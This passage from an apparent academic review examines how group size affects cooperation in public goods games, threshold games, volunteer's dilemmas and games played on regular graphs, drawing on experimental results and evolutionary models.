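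Wu and colleagues recruited 820 people from the same online market, put them in groups of 4, 20 and 40, and used the values of r in the first table of this section. Each player could contribute up to 20 tokens. Players in groups of 4 contributed 13.6 on average. With r/d fixed, players in groups of 20 contributed 14.1 and those in groups of 40 contributed 13.2, so the increase that Barcelo and Capraro had found did not appear. With r fixed, players in groups of 20 contributed 11.0, but those in groups of 40 contributed 12.7, which was not significantly less than in groups of 4.

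A second experiment with 1,132 people, all at r = 1.6, gave the same pattern: 77 per cent contributed in groups of 4, 69 per cent in groups of 20 and 73 per cent in groups of 40. The payoffs don't explain why more people contributed in groups of 40 than in groups of 20. Wu and colleagues suspect that uncooperative people were more likely to abandon the survey when they were in the largest group, but they had no data on those who left.

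Low stakes may also have raised contributions, leaving little room for group size to raise them further. Each token gave a 0.05 per cent chance of winning two dollars, so a player's whole endowment was worth two cents on average. Players contributed about two thirds of their endowment, well above the 38 per cent that Wu and colleagues cite as typical of earlier experiments.

In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019), each participant made choices for groups of different sizes. About half defected at every size, and about a tenth always cooperated. The rest showed a slight tendency to switch from defecting to cooperating as the group grew. A minority of players can therefore produce a positive average effect of group size.

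Meta-analyses haven't settled the question. Nosenzo and colleagues cite one by Zelmer from 2003, which covered 27 experiments and found a positive effect of group size that was significant only at the 10 per cent level. *Institutions and Cooperation*, a newer meta-analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, covers social dilemmas more generally. It found that people cooperate more when their interests conflict less, but found only inconsistent support for an effect of group size. If the direction of the effect depends on whether r or r/d is fixed, and on how high r/d is, an average over all experiments will tend to be near zero even if size matters in most of them.

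### Concern for the total benefit

The simplest explanation for the positive effect at fixed r/d is that people care somewhat about what others earn. Suppose a player gives weight 1 to its own earnings and weight a to those of each other member. Contributing one unit costs the player 1 − r/d and brings r/d to each of the d − 1 others, so the player contributes if

a > (1 − r/d) / [(d − 1) · r/d].

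This rearranges a model by the economists Charness and Rabin that Barcelo and Capraro tested. With r/d = 0.3, the weight needed is 0.78 in a group of 4, 0.26 in a group of 10, 0.06 in a group of 40 and 0.02 in a group of 100. With r/d = 0.75, it is 0.11 in a group of 4 and lower in larger groups.

These numbers fit the results of Isaac and colleagues quite well. Players contributed 18 per cent where the weight needed was 0.78, 26 per cent where it was 0.26, and between 38 and 44 per cent wherever it was 0.11 or less. We would expect this pattern if many people care a little about others and many don't care at all. Once the weight needed is low enough for everyone who cares to contribute, enlarging the group brings in no more contributors.

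The model also predicts that size matters little when r is fixed, because the growing number of beneficiaries nearly makes up for the shrinking benefit to each. At r = 1.6 the weight needed is 0.50 in a group of 4, 0.61 in a group of 20 and 0.62 in a group of 40. This agrees with Weimann and colleagues' results for groups of 20 to 60. It can't explain why groups of 100 contributed half as much as groups of 8, since at r = 2 the weight needed rises only from 0.43 to 0.49 between those sizes.

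Isaac and colleagues derived the same formula differently. They suppose that a player contributes in the hope of encouraging others, and calculate how much each of the others must contribute in return for the player to break even. Per token the player contributes, this amount is exactly the right-hand side above. With r/d = 0.3, it is 0.78 tokens in a group of 4 but 0.02 tokens in a group of 100, which seems much easier to hope for. They tested this idea with groups of 40 and r/d = 0.03, for which the formula gives 0.83, close to the value for groups of 4 with r/d = 0.3. The players contributed little, as predicted, but the result supports both explanations because they share a formula.

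The length of the game helps to distinguish signalling from concern for others' earnings. In groups of 10 with r/d = 0.3, contributions fell from 58 to 7 per cent in two groups of experienced players who knew they would play 40 rounds, and from 51 to 19 per cent in one group that had 60 rounds. The slower fall in the longer game suggests that players thought about the rounds still to come, though three groups are thin evidence. Barcelo and Capraro's players contributed more in larger groups even though there were no future rounds in which anyone could respond to a signal, so concern for others' earnings can explain that result but signalling can't.

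Weimann and colleagues propose that cooperation depends on how obvious it is that everyone gains from cooperating. They measure this by the difference between r/d and 1/d, the value above which the group gains from cooperation, which equals (r − 1)/d. With r/d fixed, this difference grows with the group but levels off, so each added member should increase cooperation less. Groups of 20 with r/d = 0.06 and groups of 100 with r/d = 0.02 have the same difference, 0.01, and they contributed 12 and 13 per cent. In nine of twelve regressions, a curve based on this difference fitted the data better than group size, r/d, r, or the smallest share of members who must contribute for contributors to break even.

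The curve does not fit perfectly. For r = 3.6 it implies contributions of about 29 per cent in groups of 30 and 24 per cent in groups of 60, but groups of both sizes contributed 26 per cent. The measure also does not explain why an obvious benefit would lead a selfish player to contribute, so it works only if players have some concern for others or some hope of influencing them.

### Why numbers might discourage cooperation

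In Barcelo and Capraro's prisoner's dilemma, groups of eleven cooperated less than pairs, and concern for total earnings can't explain the difference. A cooperator gives up 10 cents so that the others gain 30 in total, whatever the group size, so cooperating is worthwhile for anyone who values others' earnings at least a third as much as their own.

A dislike of inequality would produce that result. If everyone else cooperates, a defector in a pair ends up 40 cents ahead of its partner, but a defector in a group of eleven ends up only 13 cents ahead of each of the others. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player cooperates here if its dislike of being ahead has a weight of at least 0.25 in a pair and 0.77 in a group of eleven. In the public goods game, however, a defector is always ahead of each contributor by exactly the amount that contributor put in, so the model predicts no effect of group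 size, but Barcelo and Capraro found a large one. A more general version of the Charness and Rabin model, which combines both motives, fits both games but has two free parameters.

Barcelo and Capraro prefer a model with no free parameters, in which each player imagines that everyone cooperates and then estimates the chance that nobody breaks away. In a group of d players, if each of the others breaks away with probability t, that chance is (1 − t)^(d−1). In their prisoner's dilemma, t is one third whatever the group size, so the chance drops from 67 per cent in a pair to 2 per cent in a group of eleven. In their public goods game, full cooperation is worth so much more in a large group that t falls from 0.33 with four players to 0.03 with forty, and the chance rises slightly, from 30 to 36 per cent. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect in both games, but Barcelo and Capraro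 admit that its numerical predictions are still some way off.

In repeated games, a larger group size can reduce cooperation in other ways. Nosenzo and colleagues discuss the "bad apple" hypothesis, that most people cooperate only as long as everyone else does, so one free-rider is enough to make cooperation unravel. If one person in ten is a free-rider, 81 per cent of pairs contain none, but only 43 per cent of groups of eight. This would explain why contributions at r/d = 0.75 fell faster in the larger groups. But almost every group of 100 would contain a free-rider, and Isaac and colleagues' groups of 100 still contributed about 40 per cent, so one free-rider isn't always enough to do this.

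A player in a small group may also have more reason to think that others will notice and respond. *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) models this for a benefit that one contributor can provide to everyone, such as a review of a new restaurant. In each period a member is able to contribute with probability q. If nobody provides the good, the group stops cooperating for a while as punishment. A member who could contribute but doesn't therefore triggers the punishment only if no other member is able to contribute, which has probability (1 − q)^(d−1) in a group of size d. With q = 1/2, that is 50 per cent in a pair, 6 per cent in a group of five and 0.2 per cent in a group of ten.

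The same probability is also the chance that a member who can't contribute goes without the good. Larger groups are therefore more worth keeping together, but also easier to exploit. Wang and Zudenkova show that, for a range of parameter values, growth strengthens the incentive to contribute in small groups and weakens it in large ones. They cite a study of Chinese Wikipedia by Zhang and Zhu, who found that the remaining contributors wrote less after an outside event shrank the group. That fits the model if the community was still small enough for growth to strengthen the incentive, but it also fits if contributors simply wanted more readers.

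### Expectations and perceived efficacy

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they think others will. Group size could change how much they contribute just by changing what they expect of others. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, asked the same participants how much they would contribute, depending on what others did, in groups of different sizes. The share of conditional cooperators was the same at every size. But participants' choices implied that they expected more cooperation in larger groups, and cooperation was higher there.

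Wu and colleagues measured how much players expected others to contribute, how strongly they believed the group could achieve the best result together (perceived efficacy), and how much conflict of interest they perceived. With r fixed at 1.6, players in groups of 20 expected others to contribute 9.6 tokens, compared with 11.5 in groups of 4. They also rated their group's efficacy lower (4.5 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale) and saw slightly more conflict. Wu and colleagues estimate that lower expectations account for 1.1 tokens of the 2.6-token drop in contributions, lower efficacy for 0.5 and greater conflict for 0.3. When r/d was fixed, neither these three measures nor contributions changed with group size.

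Players answered the questions after they had chosen, which weakens this evidence, since someone who had kept all their tokens had a motive to say that others would do the same. In the second experiment, players in groups of 40 also expected less of others than players in groups of 4 did, but they didn't contribute significantly less. Expectations are also unlikely to be the original cause of a size effect, since players expected more of larger groups in Li and Noussair's experiment and less in Wu and colleagues'. More plausibly, people have a rough idea of how the payoffs will affect others, and conditional cooperation then amplifies the result.

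Contributions also depend on what players learn about one another. Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, found that this information had a drastic effect in groups larger than those in most earlier experiments. Experiments of different sizes are therefore harder to compare, because a list of every member's contribution is easy to read in a group of 4 but nearly useless in a group of 100, where experimenters usually report a total or an average instead.

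### Larger groups and sanctions

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues also told some players that group members could punish them, paying one token for every three taken away. They told other players that the group would see their decisions and choose partners for a later task based on them. Punishment multiplied the odds of contributing by 1.7 and partner choice by 2.3, and neither effect differed reliably between groups of 4 and groups of 20 or 40.

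Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let players decide whether to set up an institution, instead of imposing one on them. The institution could, for example, impose sanctions or commit its members to cooperate. Earlier experiments had shown that groups of four often benefit from this option, but Detemple and Kosfeld found that groups of eight or twelve almost never managed to form an institution.

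## Group size when the good needs a threshold or has changing returns

In the linear game, a contribution is worth the same however many others contribute, so with random groups one strategy always takes over unless r is exactly at its critical value. In many joint efforts, the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute. One lookout may be enough to warn a whole group, so a second adds little. A few bark beetles cannot overcome a tree's defences, but enough of them can. In games like these, cooperators and defectors can coexist in a well-mixed population, and a larger group can make cooperation rarer but also make it easier for cooperation to start.

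### Gains from switching

In a group of d players, let s_j be the payoff that a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when j of the other d − 1 players cooperate. In the linear game, every s_j equals rc/d − c. Suppose instead that the good needs M cooperators and then gives every member a benefit v. If exactly M − 1 others cooperate, the player's contribution meets the threshold and the gain is v − c. Otherwise the gain is −c, because the good is either still not provided or would have been provided anyway.

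With binomial sampling, the average gain at a share x of cooperators is

h_d(x) = Σ C(d − 1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(d−1−j) s_j, summed over j from 0 to d − 1,

and the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)h_d(x). At a mixed equilibrium, both strategies are present and h_d is zero. If h_d slopes downwards there, the equilibrium is stable, because cooperators who become slightly too common earn less than defectors and decline again. If it slopes upwards, the equilibrium is a barrier. Cooperators die out below it and spread above it.

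In groups of more than five, no general formula gives the points where h_d is zero. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, show that the signs of the gains supply most of the answer anyway:

- A population of defectors is stable if the first non-zero gain is negative.
- A population of cooperators is stable if the last non-zero gain is positive.
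- The number of mixed equilibria equals the number of sign changes in the sequence s_0, s_1, …, s_(d−1), or is smaller by an even number.

h_d is a weighted average of the gains. When cooperators are rare, almost all the weight is on s_0. As x rises, the weight moves along the sequence towards s_(d−1), so the average can't change sign more often than the gains do. It can change sign less often, because the negative gains on either side of a short run of positive ones can outweigh them.

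| Signs of the gains, from s_0 on | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| all negative | defectors take over | linear game with r < d |
| positive, then negative | a stable mixture | one volunteer is enough |
| negative, then positive | either strategy can take over, with a barrier between | every member must cooperate |
| negative, positive, negative | defectors take over, or a barrier with a stable mixture above it | M is above 1 but below d |

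### One more co-player

Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, keep the gains the same as the group grows, which is the nonlinear counterpart of holding r/d fixed. They prove that the share of cooperators then falls at every mixed equilibrium, stable or unstable, provided that the number of equilibria stays the same.

The proof compares groups of d and d + 1 players. Start with a player's d − 1 co-players and add one more. With probability x the newcomer cooperates, which moves the player's gain from s_j to s_(j+1). If D(x) is the average of s_(j+1) − s_j over the original d − 1 co-players, then

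h_(d+1)(x) − h_d(x) = x · D(x).

The slope of h_(d+1) contains the same average. If x rises slightly, each of the d co-players in the larger group becomes slightly more likely to cooperate, so the slope h′_(d+1)(x) is d · D(x). Eliminating D gives the identity on which the proof rests:

h_d(x) = h_(d+1)(x) − (x/d) · h′_(d+1)(x).

At a mixed equilibrium of the larger group, h_(d+1) is zero and only the slope term remains. If the equilibrium is stable, the slope is negative, so h_d is positive. Cooperators therefore still increase in the smaller groups at this share of cooperators, and the smaller groups' stable mixture lies higher. If the equilibrium is a barrier, the slope is positive, so h_d is negative. Cooperators then decrease in the smaller groups at this share, so the smaller groups' barrier also lies higher.

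To finish the proof, Peña and Nöldeke use the fact that stable and unstable equilibria alternate. So h_d must change sign between any two neighbouring equilibria of the larger group, which gives the smaller group an equilibrium in each gap. They show that the smaller group also has an equilibrium above the larger group's highest one. As a group grows, it can lose mixed equilibria, always an even number of them, but it can never gain any.

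Larger groups thus have less cooperation once the population reaches a stable mixture, but a smaller initial share of cooperators is enough to reach it. A single cooperator in a very large population still can't spread, because a population of defectors is stable. The smaller required share helps if enough cooperators arrive together, or if the population is small enough for their share to rise above that level by chance.

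### When one volunteer is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, M = 1 and the gains are v − c followed by −c throughout. The single sign change guarantees one stable mixture and no barrier. The average gain is v(1 − x)^(d−1) − c, so the share of volunteers at equilibrium is

x* = 1 − (c/v)^(1/(d−1)).

With c/v = 0.5, this gives:

| Group size d | Share of volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
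|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Larger groups fail more often, even though they have more potential volunteers. At equilibrium, volunteering and abstaining have the same expected payoff, so the chance that none of a player's co-players volunteers is c/v, whatever the group size. The group fails if the player also abstains. When c/v = 0.5, a player abstains with probability 0.5 in a pair but almost certainly in a large group, so the chance of failure rises towards 0.5 as the group grows.

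Players' average payoff at equilibrium is the same at every group size. A volunteer always earns v − c, and at equilibrium a defector earns the same on average. Larger groups fail more often, but each player also spends less on volunteering on average, and the two effects cancel.

The share of volunteers still falls as groups get larger when the volunteers split the cost. With v = 2 and c = 1, it falls from 44 per cent in groups of three to 33 per cent in groups of four. If each volunteer paid the full cost, it would fall from 29 to 21 per cent.

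Peña and Nöldeke connect this result to animal watchfulness, which often declines as groups grow. The model fits that pattern, but watchfulness may also decline because each animal in a large group is less likely to be the one a predator catches, and so has less need to keep watch even if nobody free-rides.

### When several cooperators are needed

If M is above 1 but below d, the signs run negative, positive, negative, and both effects of group size can appear in one game. A larger group can also eliminate cooperation. With M = 4, v = 2.8 and c = 1, groups of five have a barrier at 61 per cent cooperators and a stable mixture at 86 per cent. In groups of six, Peña and Nöldeke find no mixed equilibrium. A player's contribution is decisive if exactly three of its co-players cooperate, and with five co-players the chance of that is at most 35 per cent. The expected benefit of contributing is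 then at most 0.35 × 2.8, which is less than the cost of 1, so defectors take over from any starting point.

If the benefit is larger, cooperation can survive in groups of any size. The next table uses M = 3, v = 5 and c = 1. "Success" is the chance that a group at the stable mixture contains at least three cooperators.

| Group size d | Barrier | Stable mixture | Success | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
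| 5 | 24% | 76% | 91% | 3.77 |
| 10 | 11% | 36% | 77% | 3.48 |
| 30 | 4% | 11% | 68% | 3.30 |

Cooperation declines less than the share of cooperators suggests. As groups grow from five to thirty, that share falls to a seventh of its starting value, but the average number of cooperators in a group only falls from 3.8 to 3.4, because the larger group needs no more of them than the smaller one. Success and payoffs also fall, but more slowly than the share, and payoffs stay above the zero that a population of defectors would earn.

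The decline in success is not obvious, because a larger group has more members who might cooperate, although each is less likely to. Hindriks and Pancs concluded in 2002 that the net effect could go either way. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, prove that success always falls with group size at the stable mixture. Both strategies earn the same there, so the average payoff is what a defector gets, which is v times the chance that at least M of its co-players cooperate. They show that this chance falls as the group grows. Success depends only on the average payoff and the share of cooperators, and both decline, so success does too. But at the barrier, payoffs rise with group size.

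A larger group can have more cooperators on average and still be less likely to reach the threshold. With M = 2 and v = 10c, the average number of cooperators at the stable mixture rises from 3.50 in groups of ten to 3.56 in groups of thirty, while the probability of success drops from 91 to 89 per cent. Nöldeke and Peña show that in large groups this happens only if the cost is low enough, which for M = 2 means below about 11 per cent of the benefit.

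When mixtures do disappear, they can do so abruptly. In Nöldeke and Peña's example with M = 6 and c/v = 0.2, the stable mixture survives in groups of up to 22. In groups of 22, about a quarter of the players cooperate and 47 per cent of groups succeed, but in groups of 23 nobody cooperates.

In all these games, cooperators lose their contribution whether or not the group reaches its threshold. Peña and colleagues also consider a version from economics in which they lose it only if the group succeeds. The gains then start with zeros instead of negative numbers, and the first non-zero gain is positive, so the barrier disappears and cooperators can spread from any starting share. With M = 4, v = 2.8, c = 1 and groups of six, the population settles at 71 per cent cooperators, whereas cooperation would collapse under the original rule.

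### Thresholds that grow with the group

So far M has stayed the same as the group grew, which suits a task of fixed size, such as lifting a fallen tree. Other tasks need nearly everyone. A hacker may attack an organisation only if enough employees have left an entry point open, so the organisation is safe as long as no more than a few ignore the security rules. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) fixes the number of members who can shirk without harm, so M rises by one with each new member.

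The table uses the same values as the previous example, v = 5 and c = 1, but allows two shirkers at every group size. For groups of five, the game is the same as before.

| Group size d | Cooperators needed | Barrier | Stable mixture | Success | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 24% | 76% | 91% | 3.77 |
| 10 | 8 | 64% | 89% | 90% | 3.63 |
| 30 | 28 | 89% | 96% | 90% | 3.55 |

Both effects of group size are now reversed. As groups grow, the share of cooperators at the stable mixture rises, approaching 100 per cent in very large groups, but the barrier also rises towards 100 per cent. Success hardly changes, and whether it rises or falls depends on the cost. Payoffs still fall. Large groups can therefore sustain nearly universal cooperation on such tasks, but only if cooperation was nearly universal to begin with.

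If the good requires every group member to cooperate, cooperators and defectors cannot stably coexist. Cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators is above (c/v)^(1/(d−1)) and dies out if it is below. With c/v = 0.5, this threshold rises from 50 per cent in pairs to 84 per cent in groups of five and 93 per cent in groups of ten. In the volunteer's dilemma, the same figures are the equilibrium shares of defectors.

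Cooperation does worse when the threshold is a fixed share of the group than when it requires a fixed number of cooperators or allows a fixed number of shirkers. Nöldeke and Peña cite an argument by Palfrey and Rosenthal that, with a proportional threshold, mixed equilibria always disappear at some finite group size. If three fifths of the group must cooperate and c/v is 0.2, mixed equilibria exist in groups of 15 but not in groups of 20. The number of cooperators in a large group varies little relative to group size but can still take many values, so any one player is very unlikely to be decisive.

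### When members divide the benefit

If the members divide a total benefit, as when r stays fixed in the linear game, each new member also reduces everyone's share. Peña and Nöldeke show that this strengthens the negative effect of group size, because smaller gains further reduce the proportion of cooperators in the stable mixture. Smaller gains also raise the barrier while the extra co-player lowers it, so the barrier can rise or fall as the group grows.

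In their example, the group needs three cooperators and divides a total benefit of 20 or 14, with c = 1. The middle row in each half of the table shows what would happen if a fifth member joined without reducing anyone's share.

| Total benefit | Group | Benefit to each member | Barrier | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | d = 4 | 5 | 31% | 92% |
| 20 | d = 5, shares unchanged | 5 | 24% | 76% |
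| 20 | d = 5, shares reduced | 4 | 29% | 71% |
| 14 | d = 4 | 3.5 | 40% | 88% |
| 14 | d = 5, shares unchanged | 3.5 | 32% | 68% |
| 14 | d = 5, shares reduced | 2.8 | 42% | 58% |

When the total benefit is 20, adding a fifth member still lowers the barrier, though by less than if each member's share stayed the same. When the total is 14, the barrier rises because the smaller shares outweigh the effect of the extra co-player. As groups grow further, the mixtures disappear, at size six when the total is 14 and at size seven when it is 20. If each member kept a benefit of 5, the mixtures would survive at every size.

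The N-person stag hunt of Pacheco and colleagues adds a threshold to the ordinary public goods game. If at least M members contribute, each member gets rjc/d, where j is the number of contributors. Otherwise the pool pays nothing. Contributing changes a member's payoff by −c if the group still falls short of M, by rcM/d − c if it brings the group to exactly M, and by rc/d − c if the others had already reached M. If r > d, the last change is positive, and a population of all contributors or all defectors is stable. If r < d, the last change is negative, but the contribution that reaches the threshold can still be worth making, so a mixture may survive where the linear game would leave only defectors.

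With M = 3, r = 4 and groups of five, the barrier is at 41 per cent cooperators and the stable mixture at 82 per cent. In groups of six, these fall to 35 and 69 per cent if r/d stays at 0.8. If r stays at 4 instead, both equilibria vanish and defectors take over. Whether r or r/d is held fixed therefore matters even more than in the linear game, because it can decide whether there is any cooperation.

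### Discounting and synergy

Returns can also change gradually instead of at a threshold. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) model this in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* by making each further contribution worth δ times the one before. The first adds rc/d to every member's share and the second adds δrc/d. If δ < 1, returns are discounted, as when yeast cells release an enzyme that frees food but soon have as much food as they can use. If δ > 1, contributions reinforce one another, as in some chemical reactions that speed up more than proportionally with the amount of enzyme. If δ = 1, the game is linear.

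The gain from switching is s_j = rcδ^j/d − c, and its average has a simple form:

h_d(x) = (rc/d)(1 − x + δx)^(d−1) − c.

Setting this to zero gives the only possible mixed equilibrium,

x* = [1 − (d/r)^(1/(d−1))] / (1 − δ).

Cooperators can invade a population of defectors if r > d, and they can resist invasion by defectors if rδ^(d−1) > d. With discounting, there is a range of group sizes in which cooperators can invade but cannot resist invasion, so the two strategies coexist.

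When r = 50 and δ = 0.7, cooperators take over the population in groups of up to six. They make up 93 per cent of it in groups of seven, 55 per cent in groups of ten and 16 per cent in groups of twenty, and they disappear once groups reach fifty. Adding an eleventh member to groups of ten lowers their frequency from 55 to 47 per cent. If the eleventh member left everyone's share of each contribution unchanged, the frequency would fall only to 50 per cent, so the extra co-player accounts for more of the drop than the smaller shares do.

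With synergy, large groups can favour cooperation even though members divide the benefit. For r = 3 and δ = 1.1, the outcome changes twice as groups grow:

- In groups of two or three, cooperators take over, because a contribution at least pays for itself.
- In groups of 4 to 21, defectors take over. Shares have shrunk, and there are too few contributors for synergy to make up for it.
- From 22 members on, either strategy can take over. The barrier is above 99 per cent at first, then falls to 59 per cent in groups of 50 and 36 per cent in groups of 100.

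*Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) reports the same order in a model where synergy and discounting occur at random. As groups grow, the increase in size first helps cooperation, then hinders it, then helps it again. Very large groups help only if each contribution keeps adding more than the one before. With δ = 1.1, the fiftieth contribution is worth 107 times as much as the first, and the hundredth more than 12,000 times as much. Few real goods could sustain that growth for long. If returns eventually level off, the gains turn negative again at the end of the sequence, and the game resembles one with a threshold.

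With stronger synergy, the barrier can rise and then fall as groups grow. When r = 3 and δ = 1.5, it rises from 20 per cent in groups of four to 30 per cent in groups of seven, because each member's share shrinks quickly while groups are small. It then falls to 21 per cent in groups of twenty.

These results assume very large populations, but they do not arise only from that assumption. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026), simulations of well-mixed populations closely match the replicator equation for nonlinear games, including when individuals play some games in pairs and others in threes.

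### Rewards for volunteers

Incentives can change with group size too. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) adds a reward that volunteers share. A lone volunteer gets the whole reward, which can make volunteering worthwhile even when the group cannot reach its threshold. With a high threshold, the game can have two stable mixtures, one with few volunteers and one with many, with a barrier between them.

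If the total reward stays the same as the group grows, Peña and Nöldeke's result applies and all three equilibria fall. Chen and colleagues instead find that the lower stable mixture rises with group size, and that the share of volunteers approaches a fixed level above zero in very large groups. The total reward in their model must therefore grow with the group, because a fixed reward split among that many volunteers would leave each with almost nothing.

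As groups grow in their model, the lower mixture eventually meets the barrier, both disappear, and the population jumps to the mixture with many volunteers. If groups then shrink, the population stays near that mixture. Two populations with the same group size and payoffs can therefore have very different shares of volunteers because groups in one used to be larger.

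## Groups made of neighbours on a regular graph

Random groups break up after every game, so in a large population a cooperator is no more likely than a defector to meet other cooperators. On a graph, individuals play with the same neighbours each time and also copy strategies from them. Cooperators therefore end up beside other cooperators more often than they would by chance, even though nobody chooses partners.

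### One game organised, k games joined

Each individual on a regular graph organises one public goods game with its k neighbours, so each group has d = k + 1 players. Each individual also joins the k games its neighbours organise, which makes g = k + 1 games in total. A cooperator contributes c to each game.

*Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023) uses the most common setting in simulations, a square lattice whose opposite edges join so that no player is at a border. Each player takes part in five groups of five, one centred on itself and the others on its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. In the group centred on its northern neighbour, a player also meets the individuals to its north-east, to its north-west and two steps to its north, none of whom is its neighbour. Their contributions go into a pool that the player shares, so its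 payoff depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

On the square lattice, 13 individuals affect one player's payoff: the player, its four neighbours, the four individuals diagonal to it and the four two steps away in a straight line. Li, Wu and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions*, draw the case k = 3, where the number is ten. On any regular graph without triangles or squares, the number is k² + 1, which would be 17 for k = 4. The square lattice has only 13 because you can reach each diagonal individual through two neighbours, so the 12 two-step routes lead to eight individuals.

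Mikkelsen and Bach (2016) suggest in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs* that such repeats make players behave as if they belonged to a much smaller well-mixed population. They estimate the repeats from the clustering coefficient, which measures how many triangles a graph has. This coefficient is zero on the square lattice, so their estimate would miss the four repeats there.

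### Counting shared groups

How much one individual's contribution matters to another depends on how many groups the two share. They share a group if its organiser is a neighbour of both, or is one of the two and a neighbour of the other. A player therefore shares

- k + 1 groups with itself;
- two groups with a neighbour (one organised by each), plus one for every neighbour they have in common;
- one group with someone two steps away for every neighbour they have in common;
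- no groups with anyone further away.

Let Q be the sum, over all cooperators, of the number of groups each one shares with a given player. If the player cooperates, the sum includes the player itself. Each shared group counted in Q adds rc/d to the player's payoff, so over all its games a defector earns rcQ/d and a cooperator earns rcQ/d − (k + 1)c.

The largest possible Q is (k + 1)², because each of the k + 1 groups has k + 1 places. On the square lattice, the player fills five of these 25 places, its four neighbours fill eight, the four diagonal individuals fill eight, and the four individuals two steps away in a straight line fill four. A diagonal individual therefore affects the player's payoff as much as a neighbour does, although the player never copies its strategy directly.

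A player that switches to cooperation adds k + 1 to its own Q and so changes its payoff by rc − (k + 1)c. This is k + 1 times the change from switching in a single random group. With r = 3 and c = 1 on the square lattice, a cooperator loses 2 over five games by contributing, or 0.4 per game, the same as in a random group. The graph doesn't change the return on a player's own contribution, so if cooperators do better on a graph, the difference must come from other players' contributions.

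The next table gives the counts for several regular graphs. The kagome lattice consists of triangles that touch only at their corners.

| Graph | k | d and g | Groups shared with a neighbour | Groups shared with someone two steps away | Individuals who affect one payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Honeycomb lattice | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 13 |
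| Kagome lattice | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 or 2 | 19 |
| Square lattice with diagonal neighbours | 8 | 9 | 4 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 | 25 |

The square and kagome lattices have the same group size and the same number of games per player. On the kagome lattice, neighbours fill 12 of the 25 places in a player's games and individuals two steps away fill eight. These numbers are reversed on the square lattice. On a graph without triangles where everyone has k neighbours, individuals two steps away fill a share k(k − 1)/(k + 1)² of the places. This share rises with group size, from 48 per cent at k = 4 to 86 per cent at k = 20.

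Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, argue that shared groups act as extra links between players who are not neighbours. Their simulations support this. When players almost always copied whoever earned more, cooperators in games between pairs on the square lattice needed r = 2, the same as with random pairs. In groups of five, the square lattice helped cooperators survive at r below 5, just as lattices with triangles help them in games between pairs.

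### Five cooperators among defectors

In a plus-shaped cluster on the square lattice, a central player and its four neighbours cooperate and everyone else defects. Let c = 1. Each arm of the plus shares five groups with itself, two with the centre, two with each of the arms diagonal to it and one with the opposite arm, so its Q is 12. A defector diagonal to the centre shares two groups with each of the two arms next to it and two with the centre, so its Q is 6.

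| Position | Q | Payoff from five games | r = 3 | r = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 13 | 2.6r − 5 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Arm | 12 | 2.4r − 5 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Defector diagonal to the centre | 6 | 1.2r | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Defector beyond the tip of an arm | 3 | 0.6r | 1.8 | 2.7 |

An arm earns more than the defector beyond its tip if r is above 2.78, and more than the diagonal defectors if r is above 4.17. Both values are below the 5 that cooperators need in random groups. When r is between 2.78 and 4.17, the plus tends to grow outwards at its tips while defectors invade at its corners.

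Under pairwise comparison with weak selection, the expected number of cooperators rises if these payoff differences, added over the 12 links that join a cooperator to a defector, come to more than zero. Eight of the links run from an arm to a diagonal defector and four from an arm to a defector beyond its tip. The total is 8(1.2r − 5) + 4(1.8r − 5), which is positive if r is above 3.57.

Other arrangements give very different results. A lone cooperator earns r − 5 and each of its neighbours earns 0.4r, so the cooperator does better only if r is above 8.33. If cooperators fill one half of a large lattice and defectors the other, a cooperator on the straight border earns 3.6r − 5 and the defector facing it earns 1.4r, so the cooperator does better if r is above 2.27. Cooperation that starts from one individual must pass through unfavourable arrangements before it reaches favourable ones, so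 the critical r depends on how strategies are typically arranged and can't be calculated from a single cluster.

### How copying puts like beside like

Suppose payoffs have no effect. A random individual dies, and a copy of one randomly chosen neighbour, the parent, takes its place. One of the newcomer's k neighbours is the parent, which has the same strategy. The other k − 1 are each two steps from the parent, through the newcomer's position.

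Let q_C be the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q_D the same probability for a neighbour of a defector. Someone two steps from a cooperator cooperates with probability q_C · q_C + (1 − q_C) · q_D, depending on whether the individual in between was a cooperator or a defector. Once the arrangement has settled, newcomers have on average the same neighbourhoods as everyone else with their strategy, so

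k · q_C = 1 + (k − 1)[q_C · q_C + (1 − q_C) · q_D].

*Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* gives this equation for any number of strategies and credits the solution to Ohtsuki and Nowak. We also know that the links between cooperators and defectors must come to the same number from either side, so x(1 − q_C) = (1 − x)q_D, where x is the share of cooperators. Together the two equations give

q_C = [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1) and q_D = (k − 2)x/(k − 1).

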